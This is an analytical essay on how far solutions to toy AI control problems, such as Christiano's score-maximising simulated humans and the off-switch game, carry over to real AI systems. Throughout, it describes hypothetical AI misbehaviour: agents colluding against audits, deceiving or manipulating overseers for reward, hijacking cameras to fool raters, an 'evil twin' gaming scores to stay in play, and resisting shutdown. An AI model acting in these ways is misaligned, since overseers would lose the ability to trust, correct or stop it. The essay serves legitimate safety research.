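# Whether Progress on Toy Control Problems Transfers to Real AI Control, and How to Judge the Gap

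## What a toy control problem is

A toy control problem is a simplified version of the problem of getting AI systems to do what their operators want, made small or clean enough for researchers to solve or analyse in full. Some are games between an agent and whoever judges its work, and others are thought experiments in which people stand in for machines. Researchers who work on toy problems hope that the solutions will also work for real AI systems, and much of the disagreement about this research is over whether they will.

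Around early 2016, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher at UC Berkeley, described a toy problem in the form of a thought experiment in *Modeling AI control with humans*, a post on his AI control blog. He had been trying to design a trustworthy AI out of components that each maximise a reward. He reasoned that a scheme that worked for such components should also work for greedy humans, who are easier to picture.

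### Simulated people who work for a score

Suppose a builder has a program that simulates a human being, and can run as many copies of it as the hardware allows. The builder sends a simulation input as a string of bits and receives its output the same way. At any time, the builder can give the simulation a score from 0 to 1. The builder can also save a snapshot of the simulation, stop it, and restart it later from any snapshot. A restarted simulation remembers nothing that happened after the snapshot, so the builder can ask the same person the same question, in the same state of mind, a thousand times.

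The simulated person is ordinary except in having a single goal. To the best of their abilities, they maximise

E[s | s ≠ ⊥],

where s is the next score, E is the expected (average) value, and ⊥ means that the builder gives no score. The vertical bar stands for "given that": the person averages only over the outcomes in which a score arrives. They care about the very next score and nothing after it, so they have no reason to accept a low score now in return for high ones later.

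The condition also means that the builder has to be careful about when to give scores, as well as how high they are. A piece of work that would earn 0.9 half of the time and 0.3 the other half has an expected score of 0.6. If the person could get the builder to withhold the score whenever it would be 0.3, the expected score would rise to 0.9 without any improvement in the work.

Christiano adds that the person lives in a world much like ours and uses a special computer to communicate with the builder. After each score, the person gets some time to rest and enjoy themselves, and then everything else in their world returns to its earlier state. The person stands in for a reinforcement learner, which is software that learns by trial and error to earn a numerical reward.

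The problem is to assemble, out of simulations like this, a composite system that is effective and serves the builder's interests. Simply handing out tasks and scoring the results causes problems. Christiano's earlier post *Scalable AI control* (2015) considers a reinforcement learner that plans parties and whose user controls its reward with a button. If the learner plans parties far better than the user can judge them, it will produce the plan that looks best to the user, which may not be the plan that makes the best party. It may also find that manipulating, deceiving or threatening the user is an easier way to get the reward. A clever simulated person working for a score has the same incentives.

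However, the builder can use several simulations to check one another. Christiano describes some ways to do this in *The steering problem*, which presents an older version of the same toy problem. The builder can split the work among agents with different values and limited autonomy, audit their work at random, audit the auditors, or rely on agents that look only a short way ahead. But agents that collude could defeat any checks that depend on their rivalry. Making their dealings close to zero-sum, so that one agent's gain is another's loss, would reduce this risk. Christiano still considered collusion a serious obstacle, and he knew of no compelling proposal that combined these methods.

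### The benchmark

Christiano judges how useful the composite system is by comparing it with a hypothetical alternative. In the alternative, the builder also has simulated people, each of whom takes the same resources to run, and has the same powers to stop, start and snapshot them. These people have the same abilities as the score-maximisers and differ only in wanting to be as helpful as possible to whoever is at the other end of the channel. Any shortfall against this benchmark therefore comes from the score-maximisers' motives, or from the precautions the builder takes because of them.

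Ideally the shortfall would be a small additive constant, the same however large the job. Christiano would also be happy with a system that took 10% longer, or even three times as long. A system that took 1000 times as long would interest him but not make him happy. If the helpful simulations need 100 hours for a job, these systems would need 110 hours, 300 hours and 100,000 hours, the last of which is more than eleven years of continuous running. Most users would accept the 10% delay, and they might accept the threefold one for work in which a betrayal would do great harm. Almost nobody would use the slowest system, although its existence would prove that someone can get honest work out of such parts at all.

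*The steering problem* sets a stricter test that covers more than running time. It compares a program with an imaginary well-motivated human named Hugh. The program is as useful as Hugh for some purpose if anyone can efficiently convert every project that relies on Hugh into one that relies on the program. The converted project must not take much longer, use much more computation or other resources, involve much more human labour, or have significant extra side effects. A system that worked as fast as Hugh but needed ten people to watch it would fail this test.

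The size of the gap matters because developers can leave the precautions out. In *Scalable AI control* (2017), a set of slides that shares its title with the 2015 post, Christiano made a similar comparison for real AI. The benchmark is whatever AI system actually works, and the goal is an "aligned analog" that uses the same ingredients, runs nearly as efficiently, and continues to do so as the ingredients improve. If researchers cannot produce one, developers have an incentive to "skimp" on alignment, and unaligned AI grows in influence. Society then faces a legal and political problem whose difficulty depends on how close the researchers got. A rule that makes every developer's AI systems 10% less efficient is much easier to enforce than one that makes them less efficient by a factor of 1000.

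### The vocabulary

In the 2015 post, Christiano defined AI control as "getting AI systems to do what we want them to do", as well as they are able. He wanted AI to be as good at serving our values as it is at serving any others, or as close to that as possible, and the benchmark in the toy problem would let a builder measure the remaining gap. In a December 2021 interview with Daniel Filan for the podcast AXRP, he used the name "intent alignment" for the property that an AI is trying to do what its user wants. Researchers at the safety organisation Redwood Research have since used "AI control" more narrowly, to mean keeping AI systems safe and useful on the assumption that they are scheming against people. Christiano's toy problem concerns AI control in the older, broader sense.

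A toy problem's target is the real system or situation it is meant to inform us about. For the score-maximising humans, the target is AI that learns from reward, including systems much more capable than any that existed when Christiano wrote. The overseer is the person or system that judges an AI's work and can reward, correct or stop the AI. In the toy problem, the builder is the overseer.

An idealisation is an assumption that researchers make to keep a problem tractable, even though they know it is false of the target. For example, no developer will have two AI systems that differ only in their motives. Christiano assumes such a pair because otherwise the benchmark would mix the effect of bad motives with the effect of unequal abilities.

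A disanalogy is a difference between the toy and the target that could change the conclusion. For example, a simulated human understands other people about as well as anyone does, but an AI system might be much worse at it. A scheme that relies on this understanding could work with simulated humans and fail with AI. Many other differences are harmless. Software does not need to rest between scores, but it is hard to see how a control scheme would depend on that.

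A result from a toy problem transfers if it also holds, wholly or in part, in the target. For example, random audits might keep the simulated humans honest with an overhead of 10%, and keep reinforcement learners honest with three times that overhead. The result would have transferred in part, because the audits still worked but their overhead was higher.

### Why researchers use toys

One reason to study toy control problems is that the real problem may not exist yet. Christiano wrote in 2015 that the gap between serving our values and serving other values did not seem to exist at the time. The reward button worked well for controlling the systems of the day, which were not clever enough to make it fail. A toy problem can create the missing conditions early, as in the game for two AI systems that Christiano describes in the same post. One system is a reinforcement learner that stands in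 for the human user and has some hard-to-communicate information about what it wants. The other is an assistant of any design, with far more computing power. The researcher has to specify the assistant, and a strategy for the learner, so that the learner achieves its goals nearly as well as if it had all of the assistant's resources itself. Researchers can build an assistant that outclasses a weak program long before they can build one that outclasses people, so they can study some of the difficulties of that unequal relationship now.

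Some experiments on the target would also be unsafe. *The steering problem* describes an agent whose goal is almost right, which gives it a motive to hide the error from its creator. It also describes autonomous profit-maximising corporations that could spread around the world, pay people to protect them and campaign for policy changes, until they were difficult or impossible to uproot. A trial with systems like these might go wrong without the experimenters noticing, or in a way that nobody could reverse. In the thought experiment, by contrast, the builder can stop a simulation and go back to an earlier snapshot.

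AI research also produces tangled sets of related abilities with no simple guarantees about how well they perform, which makes it hard to prove or even argue carefully that a control scheme will work. In *The steering problem*, Christiano deals with this complexity by treating abilities as black boxes with "well-defined contracts". For example, a researcher might assume a box that predicts as well as Hugh does, ignore what is inside it, and ask what anyone could safely build with it. An argument that uses only the contract then holds for every box that meets it.

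Christiano warned about this kind of simplification when he introduced *The steering problem*. He wrote that "in narrowing the problem too far we do most of the work", and that most of the opportunity for error lies there too. He also considered two opposing objections. The first is that simple, abstract abilities might be much harder to use productively than the rich and messy ones that AI developers will actually obtain, so researchers would be struggling with a difficulty that will go away by itself. The second is that the simple abilities might be much easier to work with, because every component is clean and reliable, so the solutions would fail in real systems.

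He answered the worry that the difficulty will disappear by arguing that a problem that is non-trivial for simple abilities may well be non-trivial for real ones, so nobody should be confident that it will solve itself. He conceded much of the opposite objection, agreeing that many solutions would be inapplicable and all of them incomplete, but he expected some general techniques to be useful across many versions of the problem. These replies make a decent case for doing the research, but they give little reason to trust any particular solution that comes out of it.

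Researchers who distrust toy problems can instead work on hard cases in existing systems, such as tasks that AI already does better than people and that people cannot easily evaluate. Christiano thought this was a reasonable direction and saw an advantage in working on problems that are almost guaranteed to be real. But in 2015 he thought that existing systems exposed only a small range of the possible problems, and that their failures were minor enough that developers could mostly patch them one at a time.

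### Two questions about any toy problem

Christiano asks whether a working approach to AI control would solve his toy problem of score-maximising humans, and whether solving the toy problem would give us a working approach to AI control. That is, he asks whether solving the toy problem is necessary for solving the real one, and whether it is sufficient. The answers can differ, because a toy problem might be solved by every method that works on real AI and also by some tricks that don't.

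The game between the learner and its more powerful assistant could be easier or harder than real AI control. The learner could solve the game by passing its reward signals to the assistant, which could then pursue them with standard methods, but human users have no such signals to pass on. It might also be quite hard to build a learner that fairly models a human user, and a team could spend a long time on this even though real AI control doesn't require it, since its users already exist. Christiano thought such analogies might be very useful, but also saw "a good chance" that these difficulties would prove fatal to them. He later described the version with simulated humans as a cleaner and stronger statement than his earlier toy problems.

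## Saying what a solved toy problem would show

A toy result might establish things besides necessity and sufficiency. Suppose the random audits in the earlier example did keep Christiano's score-maximising humans honest, at an overhead of 10%. Researchers could draw at least five conclusions, but each needs a further premise that the toy problem cannot establish.

If the toy is a necessary test, every method that controls real AI also solves the toy, so a method that fails the toy cannot control real AI. The audits have passed, which means only that nobody has ruled them out. Treating the toy as a necessary test assumes that it contains everything a good method relies on. If the toy leaves out some feature of real AI, a method that exploits that feature would fail the toy even though it might work on real AI.

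The audits are a sufficient solution if solving the toy problem guarantees that they also control real AI. This requires the toy problem to contain everything that could make the audits fail. That premise is much harder to defend, because researchers make a toy problem by leaving things out, and they don't have a complete list of what could go wrong with real AI.

A more modest claim is that the toy problem yields candidate methods. For this claim to hold, someone must be able to rebuild the audits from real AI components, and the audits must be more promising than ideas that never solved anything. Many disappointing toy results would still meet this standard.

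The result might also prove that something is possible, such as getting honest work out of purely selfish agents. Anyone who believed this was impossible would have to change their mind or say which of the proof's assumptions they reject. Much of the theory of oversight by debate, in which two AI systems argue in front of a judge, consists of possibility proofs. Impossibility proofs show that no method can succeed under certain assumptions, and researchers then look for an assumption to drop.

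Finally, someone might forecast that audits of real AI will also add 10% to the running time. This forecast needs the closest match of all between the toy problem and the target, because everything that affects the number must be the same in both, or the forecaster must know how to correct for the difference. Christiano does not expect theory to supply such numbers. In *My research methodology* (2021), he wrote that one might show on paper that a safe version of a system needs only a bounded amount more resources, but that it matters a great deal whether it needs 1.01 or 101 times as many, and experimenters would have to measure the multiple.

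### Christiano's answers for his own toy

In *Modeling AI control with humans*, Christiano argued that solving the toy problem is necessary for solving the real one by checking whether existing learning techniques fit the toy problem. Supervised learning, which trains a system on examples with known answers, fits easily. The builder shows the simulated person a series of examples, scores the answers for accuracy, and then takes a snapshot of the person to use from then on. In online learning, the system continues to learn while in use, so the builder keeps giving scores. Episodic reinforcement learning divides the work into separate attempts. The person sees the rewards during an attempt as ordinary information, and at the end the builder gives a single score, the average reward with later rewards counting for less.

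Generative models, which learn to produce new examples of things like images, don't correspond to a single simulated person, because it is unclear how the builder would compute the score. But many successful ones consist of a few parts that each maximise something. In an adversarial network, for instance, one part produces forgeries and the other tries to spot them, and the builder could give each job to a different simulated person. Much of robotics fits this comparison badly, since engineers put a lot of their work into specifying models and writing algorithms for a particular domain.

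Christiano concluded that most existing learning algorithms fit the toy problem, so a robust solution to AI control should also solve it. He considered the objection that AI control might require techniques nobody has invented yet, but replied that any new way of combining reward-maximising parts would also be available in the toy problem and would only make it richer.

This reply works for methods that treat the AI as a black box, but it doesn't cover methods that look inside. Christiano describes no way for the builder to read a snapshot, and the person is already fully formed, so the builder has no training process to watch. In 2026 Christiano returned to lead the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of alignment. *Returning to ARC* proposes finding explanations of how a neural network produces its behaviour, using them to predict how it will behave in new situations,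 and training it against those predictions. This plan could succeed completely with neural networks and still not help the builder in the toy problem. It is therefore reasonable to require schemes built from scores and rival copies to solve the toy problem, but it is a poor test of schemes that depend on inspecting the AI.

Christiano had another reason to take failure seriously. We might end up with AI whose abilities resemble those of the simulated humans, so it is hard to argue that AI control is "totally resolved" while the toy problem remains unsolved. This argument assumes only that somebody could build such an AI. It counts against a claim to have solved the whole problem, but doesn't settle whether a method works on existing AI systems.

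He called the question of whether solving the toy would solve the real problem "a lot murkier". A solution would immediately suggest a candidate for the real problem, because researchers could replace each simulated human with a reinforcement learner. But he expected that the result would need more work before it functioned, and he saw plenty of room for new problems that the idealised version lacks. He was fairly confident that his toy was a necessary test and a source of candidates, but he did not claim that solving it would be sufficient.

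### Starting with unlimited computing power

Some toy problems remove the limits on computing power. In an unbounded analysis, a researcher looks for a program that would solve the problem on an impossibly large computer, and leaves speed for later. Chess is a useful example because we know that programs running on real computers eventually beat the best human players.

*Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (Shannon, 1950) describes a way to play chess perfectly. Chess involves no luck once the game begins, both players can see everything, and every game must end because a game is drawn after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move. A machine could therefore list all its possible moves, all the replies, all the replies to those, and so on until every line of play ended in a win, a loss or a draw. It could then work backwards from these results. A position is won for the player to move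 if at least one move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent, and repeating this step eventually gives the right move in the current position.

Shannon also showed that nobody could run this program. A typical position has about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side gives about 10³ possibilities, and a game of 40 moves by each side gives about 10¹²⁰. He calculated that a machine examining one line of play per microsecond would need more than 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move. The division actually gives about 10¹⁰⁶ years.

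He then turned to programs that would merely play well. Such a program looks a few moves ahead and gives each resulting position an approximate value, for example by counting 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn, with small adjustments for weak pawns and freedom of movement. It assumes the opponent will choose the reply that is worst for the program. In Shannon's example, the program has three possible moves. The worst replies to them lead to positions worth +1, −7 and −6, so it plays the move that guarantees +1.

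IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, 3.5 to 2.5 in 1997. It examined an average of 126 million positions a second in its longer searches during the match (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001, *Deep Blue*). That is only about a hundred times the speed of Shannon's imaginary machine, so an exhaustive search would still have taken more than 10¹⁰⁰ years. Deep Blue won by approximating. It searched all lines to a modest depth, followed sequences of forcing moves much further, and judged positions by more than 8,000 features. After an earlier version lost to Kasparov in 1996, the team decided that the search was good enough and spent most of the time before the rematch on how the machine judged positions.

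Shannon's perfect player was a proof of possibility for something people had doubted. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that a famous chess-playing automaton must contain a hidden human. He was right about the human, but one of his arguments was that no machine could play chess at all, because each step of a calculation follows necessarily from the one before and no chess move follows necessarily from the position. Exhaustive search removes this difficulty, since the machine can prepare for every reply without knowing which one will come. Shannon's analysis was also a good source of candidates, as Deep Blue still searched a tree of moves and put values on the positions at the ends of its branches. But the analysis did not indicate that it would take another 47 years for a machine to beat the world champion.

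An unbounded analysis can also serve as a necessary test. A program that solves a problem on a real computer would also solve it on an unlimited one, so researchers who cannot write down any program that solves it, however slow, are missing an idea and not just hardware. This reasoning is less reliable in AI control if the toy problem gives unlimited computing power to the AI as well as to its overseer. The toy may then be harder than the real problem, and a method could fail on it and still be useful.

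Unbounded analysis has two well-known traps. One is to simplify away the confusing part of the problem. Consider an AI that designs its own successor and wants the successor to keep its goals. With unlimited computing power, the AI could simulate each possible successor exactly and build the one with the best results. This solves the problem as stated, but an AI has to be larger than anything it simulates exactly, so every successor would have to be smaller than its designer. The solution also avoids the difficult question of how an AI could have good reason to trust a successor whose exact actions it cannot predict.

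The remedy is to state what went missing as a new requirement. In this case, the AI must approve its successor based on general facts about how the successor behaves. Researchers then studied AIs that reason about their successors by searching for logical proofs, again with no limit on computing time. This setup was still very unrealistic, but they did not know how to solve it, which suggested that the problem once again included the difficult part.

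The other trap is to hide the confusing part in a term that nobody has defined. A researcher can write a short program for an ideal reward-maximiser if nothing in the world can affect the agent except through its senses. The program no longer works if the agent can, for instance, drop an anvil on its own head. Someone might try to repair it by writing

value of an action = expected reward + r,

where r stands for the value of everything the action does to the agent itself. The formula looks complete, but it doesn't say how to calculate r, so no computer could run it. A chess theorist who wrote g for "the goodness of a move" and never said how to find g would be in the same position. Someone who tries to write the program discovers the gap quickly. Another warning sign of both traps is that the work was surprisingly easy.

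### Reasoning about the worst case

Christiano's 2021 method uses simple and extreme cases differently. He calls an AI egregiously misaligned if it strategically deceives people and resists their attempts to correct it. He wants to find a training algorithm that is competitive with unsafe ones and for which nobody can tell a plausible story about how it leads to egregious misalignment. To do this, he repeatedly proposes an algorithm, tries to tell a story in which it fails, and uses the story to repair or replace the algorithm.

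One of Christiano's examples starts with an AI that predicts what its cameras would record if it carried out a given plan. People watch the predicted videos and rate them, and the AI follows the plan with the highest rating. In the failure story, the AI understands the world better than the raters do. Some plan would take control of the cameras, through steps no rater could follow, and make them show a fiction more attractive than any real future. The AI finds this plan when it searches for high ratings. Christiano didn't know whether or when this would happen, but nothing he knew ruled it out, and that was enough for him to look for another algorithm.

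Sometimes the story of how a proposal fails is itself flawed. A later proposal was to train AI to use only models of the world that people can understand. Christiano imagined an AI that predicts everything, including human behaviour, by simulating atoms, and never learns how the atoms relate to anything people care about. He then realized that a computer cannot run a detailed physical simulation of a world that includes the computer itself. (The same obstacle applies to the AI that exactly simulates its successors.) He had to withdraw that version of the story, but the problem returned when he replaced the atoms with a coarser model that was still alien to people.

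Christiano guessed there was a 25–50% chance of finding a strategy that looks as if it works, meaning that nobody can come up with a plausible story of how it would fail. He was not estimating the chance that such a strategy would be safe. He did not expect a proof of safety, and thought the best available outcome was some convincing arguments plus years of failed attempts to find a flaw. He also thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that no big theoretical insights were coming and that only empirical work would matter. He hoped that even a failed search would identify "hard cases", simple situations where egregious misalignment seems inevitable.

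The method depends on what counts as plausible. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, asked in a comment how Christiano decides that a failure story is good enough to make him look for a new algorithm. Shah recalled that people had objected early on to one of Christiano's schemes because it seemed unable to handle translation by people who each know only one of the languages. Shah thought the argument that later counted against the scheme was mostly a clearer and more general form of that objection. Christiano replied that he treats a story as plausible until someone proves otherwise. This low bar makes bad algorithms less likely to survive, but it can also lead him to reject an algorithm because of a strange story, even if the algorithm would have worked on any AI that people actually build.

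Many people object that the AI systems in these stories are unrealistic, because neural networks in practice don't learn to simulate physics atom by atom or deduce everything from a list of axioms. Christiano agreed, but he expected powerful models to take steps that resemble logical deduction or physical modelling, even if the whole is much messier. He also knew of no alignment scheme that works only if the AI's thinking is complicated. A bigger, messier model is more likely to have some part with a desirable property, such as being easy to understand, but less likely to have that property in every part. A scheme that fails on simple thinking will therefore probably fail on complicated thinking too.

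This is a good argument for treating failure on a toy problem as evidence, but a much weaker one for treating success that way. Christiano conceded that a scheme could more plausibly work for simple thinking and fail for complicated thinking. He answered that the method would start with simple cases and then move on to complicated ones.

A success on paper carries over to a real AI only if that AI is no harder than the cases the researcher considered, in every respect that matters to the scheme. Cleverness is only one of these. Suppose a scheme has an overseer read the AI's reasoning, and it works on paper against an AI far cleverer than any real one, whose reasoning is a list of tidy deductions. A real AI might be less clever but much harder to read, and the scheme could then fail. The same condition applies when researchers train a model to be as dangerous as they can make it and then test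 their safeguards on it.

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research pointed out in *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* (2021) that people often conflate several distinct reasons for assuming the worst. Christiano's post gives two of them. The first is that a scheme that handles every case will handle whichever one we meet, and the second is that extreme cases are easier to think about. The second is a good reason to start with an extreme case, but it doesn't assure us that the case is harder than reality.

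Recent work from the Alignment Research Center (ARC) shows how much can depend on which cases a result covers. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes an algorithm that estimates a simple neural network's average output by analysing its weights, the numbers that determine what it computes. For inputs drawn from a bell curve, the algorithm reaches a given accuracy with less computation than running the network on random samples. However, that accuracy is an average over networks with random weights, whereas training makes a network far from random and might even shape it to fool its overseers.

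In the worst case, this kind of analysis seems hopeless. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so that nobody could feasibly learn more from its code than from running it. If a network's weights were scrambled like this, studying them would be useless. ARC plans to respond by watching the training process and recording structure as it forms, which would give the overseer information that is unavailable in the impossible version of the problem. In the same post, ARC says that it does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type. It is using toy problems as a necessary test of its own agenda. It says that good toy examples on simple models of computation would be "a huge win", and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

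By 2026 Christiano thought ARC had about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI made its researchers' work obsolete. The earlier 25–50% estimate concerned a strategy on paper and had no deadline, so the 10% does not revise it. But he wrote that in 2016 he had underrated scientific understanding relative to new methods, and that work on understanding should now make up the large majority of alignment research.

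### How a false model can explain something real

Economists and philosophers of science have long asked how anyone can learn about the world from a model they know is false. A favourite example is Thomas Schelling's model of racial segregation. It starts with two kinds of coin placed at random on a grid with some empty squares. A coin stays where it is if at least a third of its neighbours are of its own kind, and otherwise moves to the nearest empty square that meets this condition. The two kinds soon end up in sharply separate areas, although the rule requires only a third of a coin's neighbours to be of its own kind.

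Sugden (2000), in *Credible Worlds*, asked what this tells us about real cities. He identified three patterns of reasoning, which all begin with the fact that some cause F produces a result R in the model:

- Explanation: F and R both occur in the real world, so F probably causes R there.
- Prediction: F occurs in the real world, so R probably does too.
- Abduction: R occurs in the real world, so F probably does too.

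All three require an inductive leap from one or a few cases to others that might differ. For AI that does not exist yet, researchers can only predict, because nobody has observed the result. A researcher who finds that audits produce honesty among simulated humans has to predict that they will do the same among future AI systems, whereas Schelling could point to real cities that were already segregated.

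Sugden considered several ways to justify inferring something about the world from a model. A modeller can check that the result is robust by changing the details, such as by replacing the square grid with triangles or hexagons. This is useful, but it only supports inferences from one model to others. For inferences about the world, Sugden relied on credibility, meaning that the model describes a world that could be real, given what we know about how things work. We are willing to infer something about Cleveland from Baltimore and Philadelphia, and he argued that we can also do so from an imaginary city whose inhabitants behave like people. He still recommended caution, because the real world is far more complicated than any model we can analyse.

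Credibility may be a poor guide for toy control problems. Christiano's score-maximisers are easy to believe in because they are people, and readers know how a greedy person would behave, but this is little evidence about whether an AI system would behave the same way. Besides a good story, Sugden wanted a model's assumptions to agree with what we know about real-world causes, and researchers know much less about what drives AI systems than economists know about what drives people.

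*Understanding (With) Toy Models* (Reutlinger, Hangleiter and Hartmann, 2016) explains why some very simple models deserve more trust than others. A model with only the Sun and one planet is false, since it ignores the other planets. But it belongs to Newtonian mechanics, a well-confirmed theory that physicists can use to add the other planets and correct the orbit. Models like this can give a how-actually explanation, which identifies the real causes of something. Schelling's model has no such theory that we could use to correct it for differences in income, or for people who cannot afford to move. It gives a how-possibly explanation, which identifies causes that could produce segregation but doesn't establish whether they did so in Chicago.

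Toy control problems are much more like Schelling's model, because researchers have no well-confirmed theory for adjusting a result about simulated humans so that it applies to a trained neural network. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano observes that he can measure how often GPT-5.6 solves randomly generated mathematics problems but cannot predict the rate from how the model works. A theory that made such predictions possible might eventually let researchers adjust results from toy control problems to fit real systems, as Newtonian mechanics lets them do for the two-body orbit.

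How-possibly explanations are still valuable. Reutlinger and colleagues note that Schelling refuted the view that segregation must come from explicitly racist attitudes, which took only one counterexample. They also describe a crude economic model in which people exchange all of their money whenever they meet, which produces roughly the right distribution of incomes. Other modellers improved the fit to the data by letting people save a fraction of their money. So a toy that gives only a how-possibly explanation can support a claim of possibility and be a source of candidates, but it cannot show that a method is sufficient or justify a numerical forecast.

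### What one success is worth

A toy can fall short of a strict test and still provide evidence. How much it provides depends on how likely a method is to solve the toy if it works in the target, and how likely it is to solve the toy if it doesn't work there. The numbers below are invented to show the arithmetic.

Suppose that researchers have 100 methods and that 20 of them would work in the target, so the prior probability for any one method is 0.20. A method that works in the target solves the toy with probability 0.9, and a method that doesn't work there solves it with probability 0.6. Then 18 of the 20 good methods solve the toy, and so do 48 of the 80 bad ones. The probability that a successful method works in the target is

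18 / (18 + 48) ≈ 0.27.

Among the 34 methods that fail the toy, only 2 would work in the target, so failure lowers the probability by 14 percentage points, to 2/34, or about 0.06. Success raises it by only 7 points. Failure is more informative because most methods solve this toy whether or not they would work in the target.

The strict claims are the extreme cases of this calculation. If every method that works in the target also solves the toy, solving it is necessary, and failure lowers the probability to 0. If no method that fails in the target can solve the toy, solving it is sufficient, and success raises the probability to 1. A researcher could roughly estimate how close a toy comes to the second case by trying it on methods already known to fail in practice. If most of them solve it, another method's success is only weak evidence that the method works in the target.

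Now suppose that the 66 successful methods face a second toy with the same pass rates, and that the two toys are independent. This means that, once we know whether a method works in the target, its result in one toy tells us nothing more about its result in the other. About 16.2 of the 18 good methods pass again, and 28.8 of the 48 bad ones, which gives

16.2 / (16.2 + 28.8) = 0.36.

Real toy problems are rarely independent, because researchers tend to make the same simplifications. Suppose that most of the 48 bad methods solved the first toy only because it assumed that the agents never collude. If the second toy makes the same assumption, nearly all of them will pass again. If 98% of the good methods and 95% of the bad ones pass, the probability that a method is good rises only from 0.27 to 0.28. Even solving ten toys that all rule out collusion could leave the main doubt almost unchanged.

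A second toy that allowed collusion would be much more informative. If 90% of the remaining good methods solved it and only 20% of the bad ones did, the probability would rise from 0.27 to about 0.63.

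## Listing the idealisations and relaxing them one at a time

A second toy problem is most useful when it drops an assumption that the first result might depend on. Researchers can find such assumptions by listing everything in the toy problem that is false of the real one and working out how the argument uses each item. They can then replace the false assumptions with more realistic ones, one at a time, and check whether the conclusion still holds.

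Suppose again that random audits keep Christiano's score-maximising humans honest. This might depend on auditors recognising bad work, so that cheating lowers the humans' expected score. It might also depend on auditors never colluding with the people they audit, so that the builder hears about the cheating. Both assumptions are worth relaxing, unlike harmless differences such as the simulated humans' rest after each score.

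### What idealisations are for

Philosophers of science sort idealisations by their purpose. Michael Weisberg's *Three Kinds of Idealization* (2007) describes idealisation as deliberately introducing distortion into a theory. A Galilean idealisation introduces distortion to make a problem tractable. For example, a physicist might ignore air resistance when first calculating how a pendulum swings, and add a term for it later. According to *Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality*, the philosopher Ernan McMullin thought such distortions were harmless if scientists could, at least in principle, replace them as their field advanced.

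A minimalist idealisation isolates a cause. A biologist might explain a trait by natural selection alone and never add migration or random drift, which is fine as long as adding them would barely change the model's predictions. Scientists also build several models with different distortions when no single model serves all their purposes. Elliott-Graves and Weisberg (2014), in *Idealization*, argue that each practice has its own justification.

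It helps to know why a toy problem leaves something out. Researchers who ignored collusion to simplify the mathematics still have to do the harder calculation that includes it. If they ignored it because they think it makes no difference, they have made a claim about real AI systems and should have evidence for it.

Relaxing assumptions produces a family of related models, which researchers can also compare. In 1966 the population biologist Richard Levins proposed studying a problem with several models that simplify it in different ways but share a central assumption. If the models all give a similar result, that result probably comes from the shared assumption and not from the simplifications. This method, called robustness analysis, can mislead if the models also share a simplification, for example if all the toy problems rule out collusion.

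Few toy problems will become fully realistic, however many assumptions researchers relax. Luo and Chua (2026) argue that this need not make them useless, because philosophers' standard account of de-idealisation is too idealised. They use examples from physics to describe ways to check an idealisation within a model, between models and by measurement.

### Christiano's amended toy problems

In *Modeling AI control with humans*, Christiano discussed three ways his simulated humans differ from real AI, and changed the toy problem to remove each difference.

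AI might be much worse than people at some tasks, even if it is powerful enough to transform the world. Christiano was especially concerned that it might be bad at understanding people. Humans can imagine themselves in each other's position, and they have mental machinery that evolved for understanding each other. The amended toy problem therefore uses a simulated person who is well below human level in some respects. A good scheme should still work with this person, and should rely on as few abilities as possible.

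AI might also become far better than people at many tasks. To model this, Christiano replaced the simulated person with a civilisation of geniuses who think for years during each second of the simulation. A scheme in which the builder personally checks the work would probably fail, because the builder could not follow the work.

Christiano noted that an AI that was very good at computation but very bad at understanding humans might pose distinctive dangers. A scheme could pass both amended tests and still fail with such an AI. The scheme might work with a weak agent because the agent cannot find loopholes, and with a brilliant one because the agent understands which loopholes the builder would mind, but it would not work with an agent that finds every loophole without knowing which ones matter.

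The remaining difference between the toy problem and real AI is that AI can make mistakes during training. The toy problem assumes that the person always tries to maximise the score, so the builder can predict their behaviour from their incentives. In the amended version there are two people, and the builder interacts with one of them at random at each step. If one has been doing much better, the builder gradually shifts towards consulting only that one. This would weed out someone merely incompetent, but one of the two is an "evil twin" who wants to influence the builder's world and earns high scores to stay in the game.

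If both people score 0.9 on average, the builder has no reason to prefer either, and the chance of consulting the twin at each step remains one half. The chance of getting at least one of ten answers from the twin is 1 − (1/2)¹⁰, or about 99.9%. A good record doesn't protect the builder, because the twin can wait for the moment when a bad answer does the most damage. Christiano thought this exact scenario was unlikely, but he strongly preferred schemes that could survive it. He expected a scheme that couldn't survive it to have a significant chance of other serious problems.

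All three amendments make the toy problem a stricter test. But Christiano chose disanalogies that were easy to express by modifying the set-up, and others may be harder to add this way. For instance, the evil twin's personality is already formed when the problem starts, whereas training forms an AI's goals gradually.

### The off-switch game

The off-switch game is a good test of the whole procedure because theorists have spent ten years relaxing its assumptions. The game asks whether an AI would let people switch it off. An AI with almost any goal has a reason to avoid this. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell put it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) looked for conditions that would give an AI a reason to leave its off switch alone.

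In their game, an agent tries to do what is best for a human but is unsure what that is. It is considering one action and has three options. It can act immediately, without giving the human a chance to intervene. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can defer, proposing the action and waiting for the human to either allow it or switch the agent off. The human knows how much the action is worth to her but cannot tell the agent directly.

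The original analysis allows the action to have any range of values. For a simple case, suppose it is worth +10 with probability p and −10 otherwise. If the human never makes a mistake, she allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so

value of acting = 10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10,

value of deferring = 10p.

At p = 0.6, acting yields 2 and deferring yields 6. The agent defers because the human will block the action if it is bad and allow it if it is good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that deferring to a faultless human is never worse than the other options, and is strictly better whenever the agent thinks the action could be either good or bad. This holds even for a very confident agent. At p = 0.95, acting yields 9 and deferring yields 9.5.

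For this to work, the human's decision has to depend on the value of the action. If the agent were shut down at random, the expected value of deferring would be a weighted average of the values of acting and being off, so it could never exceed the better of the two.

The argument relies on at least seven idealisations:

| Assumption | Its job in the argument |
|---|---|
| The human never errs | A stop always means that the action is bad |
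| The agent's beliefs about her preferences are sound | The agent is unsure when it ought to be |
| The human knows everything relevant that the agent knows | Her judgement can safely replace the agent's |
| The game lasts one round | Shutting down costs the agent no later opportunities |
| Asking is free | The agent can ask before every action |
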